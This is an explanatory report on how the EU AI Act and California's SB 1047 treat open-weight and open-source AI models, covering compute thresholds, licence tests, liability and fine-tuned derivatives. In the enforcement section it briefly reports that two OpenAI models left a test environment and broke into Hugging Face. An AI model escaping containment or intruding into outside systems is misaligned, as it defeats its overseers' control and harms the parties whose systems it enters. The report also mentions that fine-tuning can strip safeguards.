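# Open-source AI under the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

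## What open release means and why it is hard to regulate

In AI, open release means publishing a trained model so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released models this way. Anthropic instead keeps its Claude models on servers it controls, and users send requests to them over the internet.

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have had to decide what duties a developer has to the public when it publishes a model it can't later control or recall. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers, among other things, general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It exempts open-source models of this kind from some paperwork unless they belong to the most capable class. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the largest models answerable for catastrophic harm,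 with no exemption for open release. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What a download gives away

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The code that runs the model is short by comparison, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it without the developer's involvement.

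The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment involving more than 100 experts, ranks AI models by how much access outsiders have. The scale starts with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, followed by models available only through an app, models that other companies' software can query, and models that customers can also adapt while the developer keeps the weights. Next are models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. A few releases go further and include training data and code.

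Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without anyone else seeing the questions or answers. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. This costs far less than the original training. They can merge the model with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or build it into an agent that uses software tools. They can then share the result. Each copy or altered version is called a derivative, and other people can make further derivatives from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper that opposes open release for the most capable models, points out that all of this can happen without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

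The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware and skill to run, and even more to fine-tune. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### Open-weight and open-source

Most of these models are only open-weight, although people often call them all "open source". A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data is public.

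The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes the usual benchmark for the stricter term. Its definition for AI requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it fully. Some writers require more. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for weights released with training data and code, and gives OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example.

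Few prominent models would pass either test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the shortfall. Licences can also disqualify a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count Meta's Llama models as open source because their licences impose restrictive conditions and they come with code for running the models but not for training them.

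The meaning of "open-source" was mostly a dispute among software people until the EU AI Act reduced the documentation required of developers who qualify. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that a strict reading would deny the exemption to most open-weight models, while a loose one might let capable and risky models escape scrutiny. Two months later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) took a position in between. They set strict conditions for the licence and require public weights, architecture and usage information, but not training data. A model can therefore qualify as open-source under the AI Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's test.

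### What the developer can no longer do

A company that hosts its own model controls users' access to it. It can watch for and investigate abuse, limit how fast anyone sends requests, cut off an account, change the safeguards for everybody at once, or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to copies on other people's computers.

Removing or correcting an openly released model is only a partial remedy. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual bad actors. It does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and fine-tuning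 can weaken them by accident.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, both the developer and regulators lose much of their leverage over the model. The AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) recall the model. A recall can take a hosted model out of use, but for published weights it stops only the official downloads, and every existing copy still works. De Gregorio makes a similar complaint about a draft of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, because its measures to protect weights from theft have no purpose once the developer has given the weights away. Tracing a harmful act back to a particular model is also hard, because the evidence is on the wrongdoer's machine. If the wrongdoer used a derivative of the model, it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm,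 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Timing also matters because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, while waiting unnecessarily loses some months of benefit.

These problems worry legislators largely because published models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score of the best closed model publicly available 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap is probably longer, though it is still short compared with the time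 legislation takes.

### Why developers publish anyway

The case for openness starts with research. Some research into how models work internally requires access to the weights, and academics could never afford to train such models from scratch. Outsiders can also inspect a published model for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Small firms can build on it, which reduces the market power of a few large companies. A hospital or law office can run the model on its own premises without sending confidential data to anyone. Customers no longer depend on a supplier that may raise its prices or withdraw the product.

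Mozilla illustrates the benefits of open release with a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA, 2024) found this wider access valuable enough to advise the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting those then available.

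The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It does not extend that judgement to more capable models, which are the ones in dispute. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, cite the passage for the broader view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk.

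The benefits and dangers are also hard to separate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues a list of five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. Because the hospital runs the model on its own computers, its data stays private, but regulators also cannot see how it uses the model. A rule that restored monitoring would take away that privacy.

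### Measuring a model by its training compute

A law that places special duties on only some models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Both texts rely on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its most capable class, which it labels "systemic risk". SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold.

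The Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb for ordinary language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

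Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training the same model on twice as much text takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For the many recent models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, P should count only the active ones. A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

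Compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training ends and before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude measure of danger. De Gregorio objects that a rigid threshold catches inefficient, harmless models and misses efficient, dangerous ones. Open release adds another difficulty, since fine-tuning by others may change a model's behaviour a great deal while adding almost nothing to the total compute.

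### Duties before release and liability after harm

A law can impose duties on a developer before release, such as testing the model, recording the results, notifying an authority and reducing the risks found. A regulator can then penalise a developer that skips a step, even if nobody has been harmed. A law can instead impose liability after release. No official has to approve anything in advance, but if damage occurs, a court decides whether the developer should pay, often by asking whether it took reasonable care. The AI Act relies mainly on duties before release, backed by fines, though some of its duties continue afterwards. SB 1047 would have combined the two approaches.

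Whether legal duties apply before or after release matters less for a hosted model, because the company can keep taking precautions while the model is in use. A developer that publishes weights must take nearly all its precautions beforehand. Duties before release therefore suit open models well, if someone knows what to test for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* advises developers of open-weight models to go beyond the tests that suit closed models, because bad actors can fine-tune an open-weight model and remove its protections.

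Liability does not require legislators to know the right tests, which is an advantage in a field that changes every few months. But it leaves developers exposed to claims over what strangers do with their models for as long as copies circulate. De Gregorio argues that broad standards, such as the "reasonable care" in SB 1047, burden open-weight developers disproportionately and so favour closed models. The argument is strong against any duty to monitor users or prevent modification, which a publisher of weights cannot perform, but weaker against a duty to take care in deciding whether to publish, since the developer alone makes that decision. Liability may also be less of a threat in practice, because a victim would first have to show which model was involved. De Gregorio suggests combining the two approaches in a safe harbour that would protect developers from later suits if they followed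 good practice before release.

### Timeline

- **2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, the chapter on general-purpose models came later, from the Parliament and the Council of member states.
- **December 2023:** The Parliament and the Council reach a political deal on the text.
- **February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
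- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties still to come.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers of models already on the market two more years to comply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including with fines. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, would enforce the rules on documentation, copyright and training-data summaries, along with the extra duties for the most advanced models.

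## What the EU AI Act excuses open-source models from, and where the exemption ends

The open-source exemption took shape in 2023, during the negotiations over the AI Act. In June the Parliament voted for a text that placed duties on "foundation models", including those released as open source. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations responded in July with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked for duties proportionate to risk, and for a clear statement that putting an AI component in a public repository does not by itself make its author subject to the law.

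In November France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed binding rules on foundation models, proposing codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Two of them had young companies in the field, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and Mistral was publishing its models' weights. The December deal kept binding rules, but it reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models and exempted open-source developers from some of the others. This was closer to what the coalition had asked for than to what the three governments wanted.

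### Systems and models

The Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and AI models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product people use, which adds at least an interface. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk (software that screens job applicants, for example), fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, or come under the transparency rules in Article 50. The transparency rules include requirements to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to mark synthetic text, images and sound.

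The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls this exemption "surprisingly limited", which is fair for generative AI. Almost any chatbot or image generator comes under Article 50's transparency rules, so an open licence does not take it outside the Act. Losing the exemption makes little practical difference, though, because a system that is neither prohibited nor high-risk has few other duties under the Act.

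The exemption for general-purpose models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), matters more to developers who publish weights. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists a smaller exemption, in Article 25(4), for people who supply open-source tools and components to makers of high-risk systems.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), a July 2026 amendment, did not change Article 2(12), the model exemption or the 10^25 FLOP presumption, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did indirectly narrow the exemption for systems. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the amendment prohibits AI systems for making non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited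 systems, so the ban applies even to those released under an open licence.

### What an open-source provider still owes

The exemption matters only for models covered by the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Uploading such a model to a public repository can place it on the EU market even if the download is free. The provider is then the developer, not the site that hosts the files.

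| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
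| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission says the exemption exists because open models help research and the economy, and because publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to provide. The two copyright-related duties still apply because weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and honour rights holders' refusals to have their work mined for data.

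The transparency argument is stronger for some of the paperwork than for the rest. A company building on a published model can study and test it directly. But the file for authorities covers the training and testing process and the results of the developer's evaluations, which nobody can learn from the weights. An exempt provider may therefore keep no formal record of what it tested before an irreversible release. It must still cooperate with the Commission, but there may be fewer records for the Commission to request.

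### The licence, money and information tests

The European Commission set out its tests for the exemption in the July 2025 guidelines. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these tests.

To qualify, a model's licence must grant all four rights of access, use, modification and distribution. Anyone must be able to obtain the model for free, although the developer may verify users for security if it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The developer may not charge for using the model or rely on its intellectual property to restrict what people do with it. People must also be free to modify the model and distribute the result, even under closed terms, though the licence may require them to credit the author or distribute it on the same terms.

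A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify for the exemption. Neither does one that forbids redistribution, requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses, or restricts use once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences fail on the last ground, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify. It lets large companies use the model freely but requires them to display the model's name prominently once their product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Commission allows attribution requirements but disallows restrictions triggered by user numbers, and this clause is an attribution requirement that user numbers can trigger.

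Safety restrictions are even harder to judge. In paragraph 80 of the guidelines, the Commission calls for use "without any restrictions" except those on attribution and on sharing under comparable terms. In paragraph 84, it lets developers restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. Read literally, the two paragraphs conflict, but the sensible reading is that paragraph 84 makes a narrow exception. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would then probably be allowed, while a long acceptable-use policy that the developer can rewrite at will probably would not. Developers can't be sure whether a licence between these two would qualify.

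The Commission also asks whether the developer makes money from access to the model. A model does not qualify for the exemption if it is free for academic use but paid for commercial use, or if users must buy support before it will work. A model available only on the developer's own site does not qualify if users have to pay or look at advertisements. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Optional paid services are allowed, so a company can publish its weights and sell access to a hosted copy or a premium version.

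Finally, the weights, architecture and usage information must be public and clear enough for others to use and modify the model. Usage information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. Providers would have put much of this in their documentation for downstream companies anyway, so the exemption saves less work than it appears to in the table.

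### How a model loses the exemption

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, even if they pass all of these tests. The European Commission classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

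The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it carries the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards won't help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The provider can instead argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so this argument gets easier to make as the leading models improve. It could help developers of open-weight models that cross the threshold some months behind the leaders, though the Commission has not said how far behind a model must be.

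The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's autonomy, its use of tools, and how many registered business users it has. The last is difficult to apply to weights that people download without registering. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model in this class to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

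### Two models, below and above the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula for training compute, that comes to:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold, so the 30 percent error that the European Commission tolerates would not put the model over it. The total should also include DeepSeek's later training of the model, including the training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, because the Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model.

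DeepSeek released the first version of V3 under its own licence, which banned a list of uses, including all military use. Whether that version qualifies for the exemption depends on how one reads paragraphs 80 and 84. The March 2025 version should qualify because it has the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, but people can download the weights without buying it.

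DeepSeek therefore doesn't need an EU representative or either set of documentation for that version, but it must produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It has until 2 August 2027 to do so because V3 was on the market before August 2025. The same deadline can apply to later versions built on the same pre-training run.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

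6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1's training compute is nearly four times the threshold and more than eleven times that of DeepSeek-V3, although V3 has more parameters in total. Llama 3.1 would miss the exemption even with a fully open licence, and its actual licence has the 700-million-user clause. It too has until August 2027 to comply. By then Meta could reasonably argue that a model from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced.

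Grok 2, whose weights xAI published in August 2025, is a more recent release above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, though xAI has not disclosed how much text it used. Other developers are approaching the threshold. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would cross it at about 45 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025.

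### Security and monitoring after the weights are public

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the chapter on safety and security covers only systemic-risk models. The drafters assumed that this chapter would apply to about five to 15 companies.

De Gregorio complained that an earlier draft of the code made publishers guard weights they were about to give away. The final code requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. The security commitment also exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download, so each strong open release can relax the security expected of closed developers. The leading open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one on a common index, so many older closed models may already be exempt.

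Monitoring is harder for an open-weight provider because it has no logs of how people use the model. The code lists methods that don't require logs, such as incident-report forms, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse. The provider can use all of these, but it will learn only what other people choose to report or post.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

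Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on nearly five trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less than that threshold.

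If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. For V3, the lower of these thresholds is about 33 times lower than the one based on its actual training compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for people who build on its model.

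A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today. It chose a relative figure so that adapting a small model would not carry a heavier burden than adapting a large one, and it justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards. That is demanding for an open-weight model with systemic risk, but reasonable, since the developer knows that strangers will be able to do it. Models below the systemic-risk threshold fall into a gap, because the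 original developer has no duty under these articles to assess the danger and the person who removes the safeguards will almost never count as a provider.

### Too loose or too strict?

Critics of the exemption complain of "open-washing", in which a company advertises a model as open while withholding much of what openness usually includes. The French consultancy inno3 makes this complaint in *Open source and AI*. It objects that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to training data nor the practical ability to reproduce a model, and it cites Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as supposedly open models with restrictive terms.

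The guidelines address part of this. Llama's user cap disqualifies it from the exemption, even if Meta calls the model open. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example, since Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The complaint about data is stronger, because nobody can rebuild the model from the mandatory summary. The Commission replies that the exemption covers only the paperwork that openness partly replaces, and that the duties about data still apply. This is a reasonable defence of the exemption, but it doesn't justify calling such models open source.

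The opposite criticism is that the test excludes most models people call open. A small developer with a non-commercial licence gets no relief, even though anyone can download and study its weights. Developers that fail the test can still publish their models lawfully, but they must write the documentation and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. That is a real burden for a volunteer group and a minor one for Meta. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, also notes that models developed for research have exemptions. Developers can also choose to qualify, as DeepSeek did when it switched to the MIT licence. The strict test seems the better choice, because a looser one would reward companies for restrictions that make their models less useful to others.

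### Powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three quarters of a year's revenue, although the Commission has promised to act proportionately.

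WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office's preferred first step is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The office may have little choice, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

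Incidents at laboratories created the first pressure to use the powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, urged the AI Office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of the rules.

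The AI Office may find it harder to enforce the Act against open-weight developers. It can question OpenAI about a model that OpenAI runs and, if necessary, take the model off the market. A small developer outside the EU whose model is exempt does not need a representative in the EU to receive the Commission's letters, and a fine may be difficult to collect.

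## SB 1047 and the argument that developer liability would chill open release

SB 1047 had no exemption for open-source models, but its compute threshold was ten times the one at which the EU withdraws its exemption. The enrolled bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses in late August 2024 and went to the governor. Under it, a model trained from scratch was a "covered model" only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned model counted only if it started from a covered model and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

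Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when it came out that July, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold but only 38 percent of California's. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* put the price of 10^26 FLOP at roughly $100 million. At that rate, Llama's training would have cost about $38 million, which is also below California's cost threshold.

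The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source AI developers, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that Llama 3.1 was already above the 3 × 10^25 threshold. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and Meta had trained Llama from scratch. The firm was on firmer ground about the next generation. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. A successor to Llama built a year later at that rate would have used:

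3.8 × 10^25 × 4.1 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At the same price, this would have cost about $160 million, so the successor would have met both conditions. Nobody had yet published the weights of a model that large. The bill would not have taken away any models that researchers and start-ups already had, and the two sides were arguing about models they hoped to get.

### What a developer would have owed

The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and to address what happens when someone fine-tunes the model or removes its safeguards.

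SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

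Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for later violations. For the hypothetical Llama successor, that is about $16 million for the first violation and $48 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages, with no fixed limit. A developer could not use its licence to pass this liability on to the people who downloaded the model, because the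 bill voided such terms.

### Why opponents expected developers to stop publishing

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an influential paper on fine-tuning language models, made the basic argument in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (April 2024). He wrote that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a word processor, cannot rule out harmful uses. If the law makes toolmakers liable anyway, he warned, only big companies with good lawyers will make the tools.

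In a longer essay that June, *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) gave the example of Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its output on detention camps in Xinjiang was that they were a complete lie. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the resulting model, Dolphin, gave an answer describing the detention of an estimated million or more people. Howard concluded that a model is neither safe nor unsafe, since anyone can turn it into something else with little further training. A developer that must show its model is safe before release therefore can't release it. Howard wanted the law to regulate deployment, which is running a system that people use, and not the publication of weights.

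Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, worried more about uncertainty. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) warned that a developer might take precautions that seem reasonable today and face a jury years later that disagrees. Meta complained of having to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also among the critics, according to Fortune (2024). He argued that regulators should control applications and leave research and development alone.

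Those who could not train such models themselves had the most to lose. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm …* (2024) that universities depend on open models and already have far less data and computing power than the big companies. She accepted that academic models fell below the threshold. The bill threatened academics and start-ups indirectly, because Meta might stop publishing its models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* called this the "ultimate fear" among start-ups.

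Meta's incentives make it plausible that liability would have discouraged open release. Most of the benefit of an open release goes to other people, while the liability would have stayed with Meta. Such a release brings in little direct revenue, so even a small legal risk can outweigh the benefit to Meta, and a cautious lawyer would have advised against publishing.

### The supporters' reply

In July, Wiener answered Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that the bill covered only a few large laboratories, which had already promised the White House that they would do safety testing. It did not require licences or ban models of any size. Liability was not new either, because anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort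 law. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's action fund, which sponsored the bill, likewise said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that tort law often bars negligence claims for purely economic loss where a contract governs the software. That reply is weak for the harms in this bill, because people killed in an attack, or the owners of a wrecked power station, have suffered more than economic loss and have no contract with the developer. The firm was right, though, that the bill went beyond existing law. It added audits, protocols and large penalties, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. The new duties also did not replace existing ones, so a developer that complied with the bill could still face ordinary lawsuits.

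Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, defended the bill in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place. He wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He cited an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse material. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw the model. For far more capable models, Bengio wanted a democratic process to set the acceptable level of risk, rather than the most reckless company. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also endorsed the bill, according to Wiener.

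Supporters could therefore accept that the bill might stop some releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Calvin argued in GovTech that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should take responsibility for the consequences.

Anthropic supported SB 1047 only after the August amendments, when it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that it wasn't certain. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described this as cautious support. Anthropic keeps its model weights private, so it had little to lose from rules on open release.

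These arguments expose a gap in Howard's proposal to regulate only deployment. The proposal works for a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because a regulator can find and inspect the company. But a group planning an attack would run the model on its own machines and would usually be prosecuted only after the attack, if at all. A regulator's last chance to prevent the harm is therefore when the developer decides whether to publish the model.

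### Shutting down copies on other people's machines

Li's most vivid objection was that the "kill switch" would make developers hesitate to build on programs they had downloaded, for fear that the programs might be deleted. Wiener had already replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies in the original developer's possession, and that a recent amendment made this clear. Andreessen Horowitz read that limit as applying to derivatives but not to the original model.

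The enrolled bill settled the scope of the shutdown requirement by defining "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that published its weights would have had to be able to turn off only its own servers. The final text also dropped a provision that expressly let courts order a model's shutdown or deletion, which Andreessen Horowitz had quoted from the earlier version. It still allowed general injunctions.

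The bill kept one smaller shutdown duty, which required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A start-up fine-tuning an open model on rented machines would rarely have used that much.

### Responsibility for altered models

The objection about derivatives was harder to address. Under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no obligations, and no agency could change that figure, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. This answered the claim that the bill would apply to small teams working on open models.

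It helped the original developer much less. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported Wiener's assurance that developers were not responsible for an open model once someone had effectively turned it into a different one. Under the bill, though, a model counted as different only after at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. For a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this means about 12 trillion tokens, more than three quarters of what Meta used to train the original. Dolphin's developers changed Qwen's answers with a tiny fraction of the training Qwen had already received. As under the EU's one-third rule, almost nobody who removed a model's safeguards would have taken over its developer's duties.

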